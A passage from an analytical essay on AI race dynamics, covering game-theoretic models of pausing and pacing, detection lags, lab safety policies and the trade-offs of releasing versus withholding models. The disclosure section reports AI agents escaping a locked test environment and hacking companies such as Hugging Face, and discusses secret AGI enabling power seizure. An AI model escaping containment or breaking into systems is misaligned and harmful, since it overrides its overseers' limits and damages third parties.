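Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a willing rival will respond sooner. But it also makes an agreed stopping date harder to keep. A firm can break the agreement by continuing until it confirms that its rival has stopped, and the sooner it can confirm this, the less it loses by doing so.

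With the same values as before, suppose each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. The possible outcomes depend on the average delay:

- If it is longer than 2.3 years, willing firms can stop on an agreed date, but they can also race forever.
- If it is between about seven months and 2.3 years, they race forever in every equilibrium.
- If it is shorter than about seven months, stopping first can pay. Two willing firms may still race forever, but with instant detection the chance of this is at most 30%.

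Cutting the delay from three years to one would therefore remove the only outcome in which the firms stop. In this example, that happens only if each firm thinks the chance that its rival is willing to stop is between about 7% and 12%. If they put that chance at 50% and the average delay is two years, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most about 4%.

These probabilities are low because the danger in the example is so great that even a small chance of a joint stop is worth a gamble. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, the problem range under the same formulas would be roughly 34% to 42%. The practical advice is to build trust along with monitoring, and to be wary of small monitoring improvements when trust is weak.

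### Slowing down instead of stopping

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a less drastic option than a permanent stop in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which was prompted by that year's calls from AI company leaders to pace development. In their model, two firms can choose any speed from zero to full speed and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction, g, of full speed. There is no risk of disaster as long as the most advanced system stays within what safety research can handle. The firms can therefore avoid all risk by advancing together at speed g, which they call pacing.

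Suppose the hazard is h whenever the leading system is beyond that safe level. The other symbols have the same meanings as before. Starting level with each other and with safety research, two firms that pace forever each get

1 / [r − g(α − β)]

per unit of current profit. Two firms that race forever each get

1 / [r − (α − β) + h]

Racing makes profits grow faster, but the hazard reduces their value just as a higher discount rate would. Comparing the two formulas shows that firms do better by pacing together if h is above (1 − g)(α − β).

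A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing is in a worse position. It gives up growth in its own profits at rate (1 − g)α, and its rival's progress continues to hurt it. This pays only if h is above (1 − g)α. The model therefore has three ranges of risk:

- **Low risk**, with h below (1 − g)(α − β). Racing is an equilibrium, and level firms can't sustain pacing.
- **Middle risk**, with h between the two cutoffs. Both racing and pacing are equilibria.
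- **High risk**, with h above (1 − g)α. Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing at every point no longer is, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while.

With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing about 0.34. Both firms would prefer to pace, but if each expects the other to race, both will race.

Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety research, higher risk and more patient firms all favour pacing. They also find that a firm that is behind should race to catch up while the leader waits, if the leader isn't too far beyond the safe level. A rival that speeds up after a launch may therefore still be willing to slow down once it has caught up.

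### The lag between internal and public models

The results above assume that firms see each other's capabilities immediately. In practice, a laboratory may use a model internally for weeks or months before outsiders know what it can do. Fudenberg and Koh represent this delay with a fixed lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. Each firm sees only what its rival has deployed.

A firm that has agreed to pace can now race in secret for a period L before its rival sees the first sign. By the time the rival starts racing in response, the cheat has built a lead of (1 − g)L, which the rival can't close because both are now at full speed. With a constant hazard, the value of cheating is

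B(L) = 1/a − e^(−aL) × (1/a − 1/b)

where a = r − α + gβ + h and b = r − α + β + h. If L is zero, this equals 1/b, the value of a race in which the rival responds at once. As L grows, it approaches 1/a, the value of racing against a rival that never responds. In the middle range of risk, pacing survives only if B(L) is no higher than the value of pacing.

For the example with a hazard of 0.9, B(L) rises from 0.34 to 0.42 as the lag grows, and passes the 0.40 from pacing at L = 0.61. At that point, a secret race gives the cheat a lead that makes its profits 84% higher than if it had kept pacing. The same calculation gives these limits for other hazards:

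| Hazard | Range of risk | Longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Low | None |
| 0.6 | Middle | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | Middle | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | Middle | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | High | Any lag |

The time units here are arbitrary, so 0.61 doesn't correspond to any number of months in the AI industry. But the table shows how quickly a lag can rule out restraint when firms consider the danger only moderate. Racing is also a possible outcome at every lag and level of risk, although Fudenberg and Koh use a less demanding definition of equilibrium for this part of the paper.

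They suggest that outside evaluators working inside laboratories, such as staff from the research organisation METR, could shorten the lag by reporting on internal progress, provided they look at capabilities as well as safety work. Gan makes a similar distinction about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. In Gan's model, the accord can reduce risk through better safety work but doesn't slow the race.

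*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a joint pause by two countries. An agreement lasts only while each side has time to respond to a secret advance by the other, and that time runs out sooner when the countries are more alike. Cheaper monitoring and faster responses can make the agreement last longer.

The lag is probably more harmful than it looks in the model, where a hidden system is neither profitable nor dangerous until the firm deploys it. In practice, AI companies use unreleased systems for their own research, which could make a secret lead grow faster, and those systems could also cause harm inside the company.

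### What people did when they could see everything

The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gives some evidence about how people behave when nothing is hidden. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs. After every round, players saw their opponent's last choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. The winner got 100 units of play money, or 50 if the players tied. Each round paid a further 0.6 to 2.4 units, and a setback wiped out everything a player had earned in the race.

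The table below shows the earnings that the rules imply for an average game of nine rounds. The share of unsafe choices leaves out the first round.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Players | Unsafe choices | Average earnings if both always play safe | Average earnings if neither ever does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 59 | 7 |

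When the maximum risk was 10%, players had little reason to hold back, even if both did so. At 90%, two players who always played safe would have earned about eight times as much as two who never did, yet most choices were still unsafe. Players chose unsafe development more often at 10% than at either 60% or 90%, by about a third of a standard deviation each.

The odds that a player would make an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just made one. Players also tended to respond to safe choices with safe ones, and a joint pause needs this kind of reciprocity. But reciprocity can also keep a race going once somebody has started it.

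The effect of falling behind is less certain. In the most detailed statistical model, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26% (p = 0.048), but only when both players had just played safe. If the model leaves out players' first choices, p rises to 0.113. In simpler models that didn't treat that situation separately, players who were ahead made slightly more unsafe choices, though this could have been chance. Part of the difficulty is that players get ahead by choosing unsafe development, so it is hard to separate the effect of their position from that of their habits.

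*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models competing states and suggests that a state that is behind cuts corners if it is highly hostile to the leader and close enough to have a chance. If it is only moderately hostile, or far behind, it waits until it has caught up before using the risky technology.

### Why secrecy is safer in one model and more dangerous in another

In the basic race model, teams are usually more careful when they know less about each other's capabilities. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, hiding capabilities makes restraint harder. These results concern different kinds of knowledge, so they don't contradict each other.

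Armstrong and colleagues vary what teams know about their positions in the race. A team that learns its rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the firms start in equal positions and know it. They vary how soon each firm learns what the other has done since. Firms have more reason to break an agreement when they can't see whether their rival is keeping it.

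The most important difference in the assumptions is whether a firm can respond to a rival. In the basic model, seeing a rival's restraint would be useless because no firm can change its own safety level afterwards. If firms in *Racing to Ruin* could never detect a stop, they could not reward one, and endless racing would sustain itself.

The models also differ in what a firm gains from holding back. In the basic model, somebody always builds the AI and the winner takes the whole prize. In both papers by Fudenberg and Koh, firms keep earning from their existing products, so a joint pause protects both firms' earnings. A laboratory will find the profits from a pause much less attractive if it expects the first company to reach some milestone will take the entire market.

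Finally, the models differ in what causes disaster. Armstrong and colleagues attribute it to careless work by the winner, whatever the winner's capability. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it comes from pushing capability too far, or too far ahead of safety research. A firm can therefore make everyone safer by slowing down, which isn't an option in the basic model.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the basic race model with an agreement under which companies promise to donate a large part of any enormous profits from AI. Companies are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous, and they usually expect more danger when capabilities are public. Openness can therefore make a race without an agreement more dangerous, but also make it easier to reach an agreement that restrains the race.

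A launch mostly shows rivals a company's position, meaning what it could do when it finished the released system. It doesn't show whether the company is now training a stronger one. If these race models are right, a launch gives rivals much of the information that can provoke a race but only a little of what they would need to end one.

### What would settle the question

To decide which effect is stronger for AI, researchers would need to measure several things that the models take as given.

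Claude Mythos Preview was working 42 days before it was announced, and Gopher about a year before. Outsiders know about these gaps only because the companies eventually disclosed them. Outsiders would probably take longer to notice that a company had stopped training, because a laboratory that has stopped looks much like one that is training in secret.

A few months of hidden progress could be worth a great deal if customers switch quickly to the best model. If they stay with their current supplier, or if competitors catch up easily, firms have less reason to cheat on a joint pause and can tolerate slower detection. Market shares after past launches could give a rough estimate of how much a secret lead is worth.

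The cutoffs between racing and pacing depend on how much a disaster would harm the companies themselves, not on how much it would harm everyone else. A company that thinks the risk is low will race even if the public would want it to slow down.

The basic model would gain support if laboratories shortened their safety testing after learning that a competitor was close, and the models by Fudenberg and Koh would gain support if laboratories slowed down after seeing a competitor slow down. The evidence would have to include records of decisions made inside companies, since we can't tell from release dates alone whether a delay was due to caution or technical problems.

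A laboratory experiment could test the effect of visibility much more cheaply. Researchers could repeat the game by Fernández Domingos and Han but show one group of players only their opponent's position, another only the opponent's choices, and a third both after a delay of several rounds.

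## How companies have assessed acceleration before a release

Before a launch, a company can assess how much the release will speed up its rivals. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, and the three-paragraph acceleration section of its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) still seems to be the fullest account any developer has published.

### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI worried that racing could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. It recruited forecasters and asked how changing features of the launch, such as the date, the publicity and the way OpenAI sold access, would affect "concrete indicators" of these risks. It chose the forecasters for their results in forecasting competitions, so they didn't necessarily know much about the AI industry.

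The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration. OpenAI named two: waiting another six months and launching more quietly than it had launched GPT-3. The comparison is presumably with GPT-3's later API launch, since OpenAI had published the GPT-3 paper quietly.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about seven months after it finished training the model. It gave acceleration risk as one reason for first spending six months on safety research and testing (another version of the text says eight). It didn't wait the further six months or explain why not. The launch wasn't quiet either, as OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4 in a public livestream and offered it to paying ChatGPT subscribers the same day. Its doubts about how much a quiet launch can achieve probably came from ChatGPT, which it had introduced as a modest "research preview".

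Outsiders can't tell whether the forecasts changed anything. OpenAI didn't give their dates, and if they arrived shortly before the launch, they can't have influenced the months of safety work before it.

OpenAI also left out the indicators, the numbers, the size of the forecasting group and how much its members disagreed. Without these, "reduce acceleration" could mean slowing rivals by a week or by half a year. The effect the forecasters predicted would also depend on what they expected competitors to do during the delay. Anthropic released Claude on the same day as GPT-4, and Google opened Bard to the public a week later. A forecaster who anticipated those launches would probably have expected a delay to have less effect than one who didn't.

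In a separate study of international effects, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's main effect would be to increase demand for competing products in other countries. It also listed conditions that could intensify acceleration, such as government innovation policies, informal alliances between states and scientists sharing know-how. The conclusion about demand was plausible, but it predicted little that was new, since ChatGPT had already had that effect in China.

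OpenAI called its forecasting experimental and said it was working on more reliable estimates. Its system cards for GPT-4o and o1, published in 2024, have no section on acceleration, and no developer seems to have published a similar forecast since.

### Anthropic's early caution

Anthropic used a simpler rule, without forecasters. In *Core views on AI safety*, published in March 2023, it wrote that it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It also said it tried to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities, even without publishing a method. For that reason, it kept Claude for safety research in 2022 and began deploying it only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

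The size of that gap is a reasonable guide to how much a release shows about what is feasible, because a model that does only what the public has already seen proves little. It is a poor guide to demand, since ChatGPT would have passed Anthropic's test easily and still changed the industry's direction.

Anthropic didn't estimate how much its restraint had slowed anyone down. If Claude had set off the same rush as ChatGPT, releasing it as soon as it was trained would have started the boom six to nine months earlier. That assumption is very uncertain, given how little attention Meta's BlenderBot 3 got in the summer of 2022.

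Anthropic stayed behind the public frontier only briefly. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which by its own figures beat GPT-4 on most common benchmarks. Two years later it was the first to announce a major advance in hacking ability, with Claude Mythos Preview.

### From pausing alone to slowing down together

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dealt with what its own models might do. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if a model became dangerous before suitable safeguards were ready. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy always had an escape clause. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same danger level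 without equivalent protections.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. It gave three reasons (Anthropic, 2026): tests of dangerous abilities had been too ambiguous to persuade others to act, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company alone might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place. Anthropic also argued in the new policy that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

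In 2023 Anthropic worried that its own progress would speed up other companies, and it later argued that their speed limited how far it could slow down. These views are compatible, and a company that holds both is in much the same position as a firm in the racing models, which races because it expects the others to.

Williams and Freund, AI governance researchers at GovAI, disliked the change at first. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. A pause would also have been a convincing sign that the danger was serious. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old rules had given it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold. On balance they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also noted that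 Anthropic had kept all its existing safeguards. Their objection that Anthropic should push harder for regulation still stands, because the company's own argument implies that it can't solve the problem alone.

That summer, 1,171 people at frontier AI companies raised the same problem in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that described intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, asked the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI research.

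In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) lists the three steps he proposed: AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to bring in authoritarian states. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours.

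Critics questioned the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf doubted that the industry should police itself. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their calls were a bid to shape regulation in their own favour.

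Amodei had anticipated part of this, writing that Anthropic had long advocated safety rules despite such accusations. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed principles for legislation and described voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. OpenAI has also promised proposals on pacing, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Sacks's dare is a useful test of sincerity, but a sincere company could fail it, since the argument is that slowing down alone doesn't work.

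Amodei also accepted that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. A release can shorten that lead. If American companies are six months ahead and a release speeds up Chinese developers by two months, four months remain for safety work. Anyone who wants to pace development within this limit therefore needs to estimate how much each release speeds up followers.

### What current rules ask about competitors

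Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, pays a lot of attention to competitors. It requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In these reports Anthropic may appeal to marginal risk, the risk that one company's model adds, given what other companies' models already pose. If it believes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it has to explain:

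- how its current and future models and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- what good comes from keeping its models available or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. When marginal risk is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors, must also approve it.

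The policy also contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic defines these as models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whose research work has probably helped double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, if needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
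| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Risk reduction at least as good as theirs | Yes, if needed, until it meets that standard |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

To apply the first commitment, Anthropic has to estimate how fast its rivals are moving, but not how much it speeds them up. The promise to delay ends when Anthropic loses its lead, so if announcing such a model helped competitors catch up sooner, it would also shorten the period in which Anthropic had promised to be most careful. "Clear evidence" will also be hard to get, because a competitor may have a model it hasn't announced, as DeepMind did with Gopher.

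OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also lets the company adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the framework singled out this provision.

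If several companies adopted OpenAI's rule, the last condition would keep them from endlessly lowering their safeguards in response to each other. But each could still lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer, unless the condition about overall risk stopped it sooner. OpenAI's older Charter, by contrast, commits the company to stop competing with another safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

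OpenAI began rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's models were approaching the highest danger levels, and one had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also paused some training and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The pauses may have slowed the race a little, but OpenAI made them for security reasons.

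Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* resembles the other two. Its February 2025 version recommends the safeguards to the whole industry and warns that Google's adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

These policies cover acceleration that comes from AI doing AI research. OpenAI's highest danger level for self-improvement, for example, includes a system that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. But none of the policies addresses how a release will change rivals' pace.

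The question also fits badly with how companies define risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules, covers cyberattacks, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Its examples of severe harm are more than 50 deaths or $1bn of damage from a single incident. A demonstration effect is spread over many companies and months. It also depends on what rivals already believed, so a company can't measure it by testing its own model.

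Ignoring how a release accelerates competitors can make it look safer than it is. Anthropic describes marginal-risk analysis as allowing for risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but a launch that speeds up competitors creates some of those risks itself. As a hypothetical example, suppose competitors' models carry a 10% chance of catastrophe and a new model would add 0.5 percentage points. If the launch also makes competitors hurry, raising the risk from their models to 11%, the release adds 1.5 points, three times what the company counted. The next company to assess a release will then start from the higher figure. The real effect could be much smaller, but a Risk Report could meet every requirement of the policy without estimating it.

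### What a usable assessment would contain

An assessment needs outcomes that outsiders can check, with at least one for each of the three worries OpenAI named in 2023. For the arrival of advanced AI, the outcome could be the date a particular competitor releases a model that reaches a set score in a government evaluator's tests. For safety standards, it could be the number of weeks competitors give outside testers before a release. Norms are harder to measure, but forecasters could predict whether competitors will still publish a safety report on launch day.

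The company also needs to forecast what will happen if it releases nothing. The forecast has to include the next convincing demonstration by someone else, which limits how much difference the company's own launch can make. Skilled general forecasters and AI experts could both get this wrong, since both groups thought AI was very unlikely to win olympiad gold in 2025. It would be sensible to ask both groups and publish the spread of their answers.

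To compare ways of releasing the model, forecasters should answer the same questions for each one and count time from the same date. The invented figures below show why the date matters. The second column counts from today, and the last counts from the launch.

| Option | When a rival matches the model | Counterfactual acceleration | Follower lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 14 months | None | None |
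| Release today | 10 months | 4 months | 10 months |
| Release today with little publicity | 11 months | 3 months | 11 months |
| Release in six months | 12 months | 2 months | 6 months |

Waiting speeds the rival up least in this example, but it looks like the worst choice when judged by follower lag, because the rival catches up only six months after the launch.

Each forecaster should also estimate when the rival's model would arrive under every option, because forecasters can disagree about the dates but agree on how much a delay would change them. Suppose one expects the rival's model in 8 months if the company launches today and in 10 if it delays, while another expects 16 and 18. Their dates are eight months apart, but both think the delay would slow the rival by two months. Before it sees the estimates, the company should decide how large an effect would change its plans and who has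 to approve going ahead anyway. Otherwise it can easily report that a delay would help without saying why it chose not to delay, as OpenAI seems to have done in 2023.

A company can later check its forecast only for the option it chose. If the rival in the example matched the model after four months instead of the forecast ten, the company would know that it had misjudged the rival and should trust its other estimates less. The result wouldn't show whether the launch had sped the rival up or the rival had already been further ahead than anyone knew. Outside evaluators working inside several companies, as Amodei proposes, could help settle that, because they could see when each project began and whether its budget changed after the launch.

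A company that published its full assessment on launch day would show competitors which capability it thinks is most worth copying. It could instead publish a cryptographic hash of its forecasts, as Anthropic did with its notes on software flaws, and release the forecasts a year later.

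## Release, delay or silence: what each option does to rivals

A company with a new model can decide how much its rivals learn about it, and when. It can keep the model secret, brief only governments, announce it without offering access, release it quietly or launch it with as much publicity as possible.

| Option | Feasibility information | Demand information | Route information |
|---|---|---|---|
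| Full secrecy | None, unless the news leaks or staff leave | None | None, with the same exceptions |
| Private briefing of governments | Little, though officials' later actions may give it away | Little | Little |
| Announcement without access | A lot, if outsiders can check the results | Some, from partners' interest and the price | Whatever the company chooses to say |
| Quiet release | A lot for specialists who test the model, and later for everyone | Little at first, then more if the product becomes popular | Clues from the price, speed and outputs |
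| Publicised release | A lot, at once | A lot, if customers like the product | The same clues, plus the announcement |

Developers normally keep a new frontier capability secret for a while. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, from April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that about three to nine months usually pass between a capability first existing and its developer announcing it. So a company is usually deciding how much longer to stay silent.

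A quiet release mostly postpones the news. GPT-3 escaped wide notice only until its users began posting demonstrations, and ChatGPT became popular within days.

Announcing a model without giving access to it does more to stop misuse than to slow rivals. Mythos Preview's published results were enough to convince competitors that the capability was real. Anthropic also disclosed that it had not trained the model specifically for hacking. It could have left that out without making anyone less safe, and rivals would have had one less hint about how to develop the capability themselves.

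Competitors learn much less when a lab briefs only governments, but officials may then act in ways that competitors notice. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that US officials found GPT-5.6 had capabilities similar to those that led to restrictions on Anthropic's models. OpenAI then had to delay the full release. Anyone who read about this could tell roughly how strong GPT-5.6 was before they could use it.

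### What a six-month delay achieves

The numbers in this example are invented. A company can demonstrate a capability today or stay silent for six months. It has one important rival, which would match the capability in 12 months if it heard nothing.

The company thinks there is a 40% chance that the rival hasn't started work. In that case, a demonstration today would make the rival start at once and finish in 7 months, which is 5 months sooner. There is a 60% chance that the rival has already started, and then the news would help it finish 1 month sooner. The expected acceleration is

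0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6 months

Now suppose the company says nothing for six months. A rival that needs 7 months of work and would finish in month 12 must start by itself in month 5. A demonstration in month 6 is too late to bring that start forward, so the gain is zero (ignoring any hints that speed up the work itself). A rival that had already started today would be most of the way there by month 6 and might gain half a month. The expected acceleration falls to

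0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 months

Waiting therefore sets the rival back by 2.3 months on average. Two of those months come from the possibility that the rival hasn't started. A five-month delay would set the rival back almost as much, because by then the rival would be starting anyway.

The next table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Range tried | Acceleration from a demonstration today, in months | How much a six-month delay reduces it, in months |
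|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival hasn't started | 0.1 to 0.8 | 1.4 to 4.2 | 0.95 to 4.1 |
| When the rival would finish alone | 9 to 18 months | 1.4 to 5.0 | 1.1 to 2.7 |
| Time the rival needs if it starts after a demonstration | 10 down to 4 months | 1.4 to 3.8 | 1.1 to 2.7 |
| Gain for a rival that has already started (halved after the delay) | 0 to 2 months | 2.0 to 3.2 | 2.0 to 2.6 |

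The decision to wait depends most on the chance that the rival hasn't started. The date when the rival would finish alone affects the damage from a demonstration today slightly more than that chance does. But if that date is 18 months away, a demonstration in month 6 still speeds the rival up by 2.3 months, so waiting until then prevents only about half of the acceleration.

In most cases with good evidence, including GPT-3 and Mythos Preview, well-equipped rivals had already started. So a company that competes mainly with other frontier laboratories should probably use a figure well below 40%, and at that figure, delaying a release achieves less.

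Silence also makes less difference if a third company is about to demonstrate the same thing. If that company does so in 2 months, a rival that hasn't started will start then and finish in month 9. A demonstration today brings that forward by only 2 months, so the expected acceleration is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 months, and waiting can't delay the rival by more than that on average.

Leaks have a similar effect. Suppose the news has an even chance of leaking immediately, and the rival would find the leak as convincing as a launch. The expected acceleration from staying silent is then 0.5 × 2.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.45 months, which halves the benefit of silence.

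### The case for restraint

If a company doesn't know whether a rival has started, waiting gives it time to find out before making an announcement it can't take back. Announcing a capability too soon could also do a lot of harm, since in the basic race model, a strong competitor that had stayed out because of doubt can join and make everybody less careful.

A few months may also matter more now than in 2020 or 2023. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a launch that shortens the world's preparation by three months does more damage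 today than it would have in 2023.

A rival could also gain more from a speedup than it used to. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because models increasingly help build their successors. A rival that gets a strong research model three months sooner can start using it to build the next model three months sooner, and its head start may grow.

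Software security is a more specific reason for restraint. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, cites OpenAI president Greg Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", a limited period when the best AI can strengthen important systems before comparable tools become common among attackers. Anything that speeds up less careful developers shortens this window. Defenders can only use that time if they have the model, so this is a reason to give them access quietly and tell nobody else.

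Leading companies have a particular reason for restraint, because their lead speeds up rivals. Amodei admits in his November essay that "being ahead also accelerates the field", though he also hopes that Anthropic's example will push competitors to adopt better safety practices, and thinks this works best from the front. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is encouraging others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that this is a bad trade if Anthropic's own standards are still far too low. Amodei also says the strategy works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, a company could hold back its most impressive results without losing all its influence on safety.

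Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left to found Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which planned to build a superintelligent system without releasing lesser products first. In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he argued that companies in the market have to join a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs. A company that releases nothing can concentrate on research, and it gives competitors no product to study and no evidence of demand.

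### The case for disclosure

The public and governments can respond only to what they know about. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Two weeks later Gottheimer, a member of the US Congress, cited escapes by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as a reason for mandatory rules (*STATEMENT*, 2026). The main sponsors of three state laws called such reports "a warning shot to us all" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

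Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion and reported it to the police. Without OpenAI's disclosure, though, legislators might have heard about the break-in but not that AI agents had carried it out on their own.

With this disclosure, OpenAI also showed its competitors that its models, including an unreleased one, could find an unknown flaw and break into a real company's systems. If a warning is detailed enough for policymakers to act on, rivals will usually learn something from it about what is feasible.

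Kokotajlo makes the most developed argument against secrecy, though he used to hold the opposite view. He expects a company that builds artificial general intelligence to hide it for months while using it to automate its own research. A few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the system was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. He thinks so few people would probably miss a serious flaw.

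Even if the system worked perfectly, this small group would have extraordinary power. Its members could use the system to take over the government, or hold on to power because they feared prosecution for risks they had taken earlier. Kokotajlo once hoped to prevent this by making sure responsible people built such a system first, but he now thinks even they would be tempted.

His argument also shows a weakness in briefing only governments. A president who knew about the project might see a whistleblower as a traitor and help keep the project secret. Kokotajlo points out that the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

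He does not propose publishing everything. Once its models reached set scores, a company would:

- publish the results of its best internal models on important capability tests
- give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it still uses internally
- publish its argument that its work is safe, and let employees criticise it in public.

The company would keep its weights and code. Kokotajlo thinks this approach could bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to checking the company's safety claims. He accepts that some bad actors would learn things sooner, and says he isn't confident in the details. Rivals would regularly learn what is possible, but much less about how to achieve it.

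Gradual release also lets people prepare. Sutskever said in the same interview that he had come to place more importance on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance". He thinks that almost nobody can imagine very powerful AI, including most people who work on it, and that reading an essay about it is no substitute for seeing it. He said his change of mind might affect SSI's plans, but that even his original plan would have involved some gradual release.

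Patel added that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mainly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. That argument works well for faults that show up in ordinary use and leave time for repairs, but is weaker for a system whose first failure could do irreversible harm.

Sutskever also predicted that as AI became visibly more powerful, fierce competitors would start working together on safety and governments would want to act. Much of this happened within a year. The Hugging Face incident seems to have contributed to this at least as much as any product launch, so companies may get some of the same benefit by reporting failures promptly, without advertising every new ability.

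A commenter on *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* doubted that a sudden secret leap was likely, because many companies would be competing to make the same progress. If so, hiding one model for a few months is less dangerous than Kokotajlo fears, but it also achieves less, because a rival is probably close behind.

### When rivals would get there anyway

The usual argument against restraint is that rivals would build the same capability anyway. This is right if they are already well into their own projects, or if someone else is about to give an equally convincing demonstration. In the worked example, a rival that has certainly started gains one month from a launch today and half a month from a launch six months later. The delay therefore slows that rival by only two weeks, and few companies would give up six months of sales for that.

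The reply is much weaker if a rival has the money, chips and people but doubts that the project will work, and nobody else is close to showing that it does. The rival might still succeed eventually, but succeeding several months later could matter a great deal if safety researchers can use the time.

Kokotajlo once thought that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, but he now thinks they will race "pretty much as hard as they can regardless". Even so, a launch can lead them to move chips and staff away from approaches that aren't working.

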